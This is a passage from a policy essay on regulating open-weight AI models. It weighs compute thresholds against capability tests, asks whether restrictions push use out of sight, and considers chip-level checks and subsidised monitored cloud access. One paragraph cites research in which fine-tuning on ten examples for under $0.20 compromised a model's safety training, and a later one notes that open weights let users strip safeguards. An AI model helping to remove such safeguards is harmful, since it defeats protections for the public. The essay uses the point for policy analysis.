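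Capability tests measure danger more directly than computing thresholds do, but they are expensive, and developers can run them only after building the model. A regulator could combine the two by using a fairly low computing threshold to trigger a short screening test, whose results could decide whether the model needs a full one. The regulator would also need the power to require tests of smaller models, especially specialised ones such as ESM3, whose danger has little to do with its size.

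For open-weight models, the test has to cover what the model can do without its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on this scale will not reach a computing threshold.

### Whether restrictions push use out of sight

Gomes also objects that restricting open weights can make AI less safe. People who can't get a model openly may turn to unapproved tools, providers abroad or illegal supply chains, where oversight is weaker. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

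In both examples, people got around restrictions, but not restrictions on open weights. The smugglers moved hardware, and the employees already had access to public tools. Gomes's prediction is plausible, but this evidence can't show how many people would switch or how much harm they would do.

The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a duty. A required safety test delays a passing model by a few weeks, and a documentation duty doesn't limit access at all. But the duties could become so expensive that developers stop publishing their models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. If American rules made American releases rare, users could easily switch to Chinese models, and American regulators would have less influence over how those models were tested.

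Buytaert proposes that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. This is a sensible standard for an outright ban, but the second condition could be too strict if a government ignored the value of delay. Blocking a release may be worthwhile even if a foreign developer publishes a similar model six months later.

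Open weights can also hide how a model is used, because people can download it and run it in private. Gomes accepts that the features letting poorer countries run their own AI also let people remove safeguards and work unsupervised.

Gomes would therefore put some checks into the chips that run the models. The chips could produce verifiable records of large training runs and limit the computing available for work that lacks such a record. These checks would take years to spread and wouldn't cover chips already in use. Gomes acknowledges that they raise civil-liberties problems.

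Monitored cloud services with subsidised access would be quicker to provide. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered graphics processors. If a government blocked the general release of a dangerous model's weights, it could pay for vetted researchers elsewhere to use the model through such a service. Some people would still try to get around the restriction, but a university without its own data centre could study the model legally.
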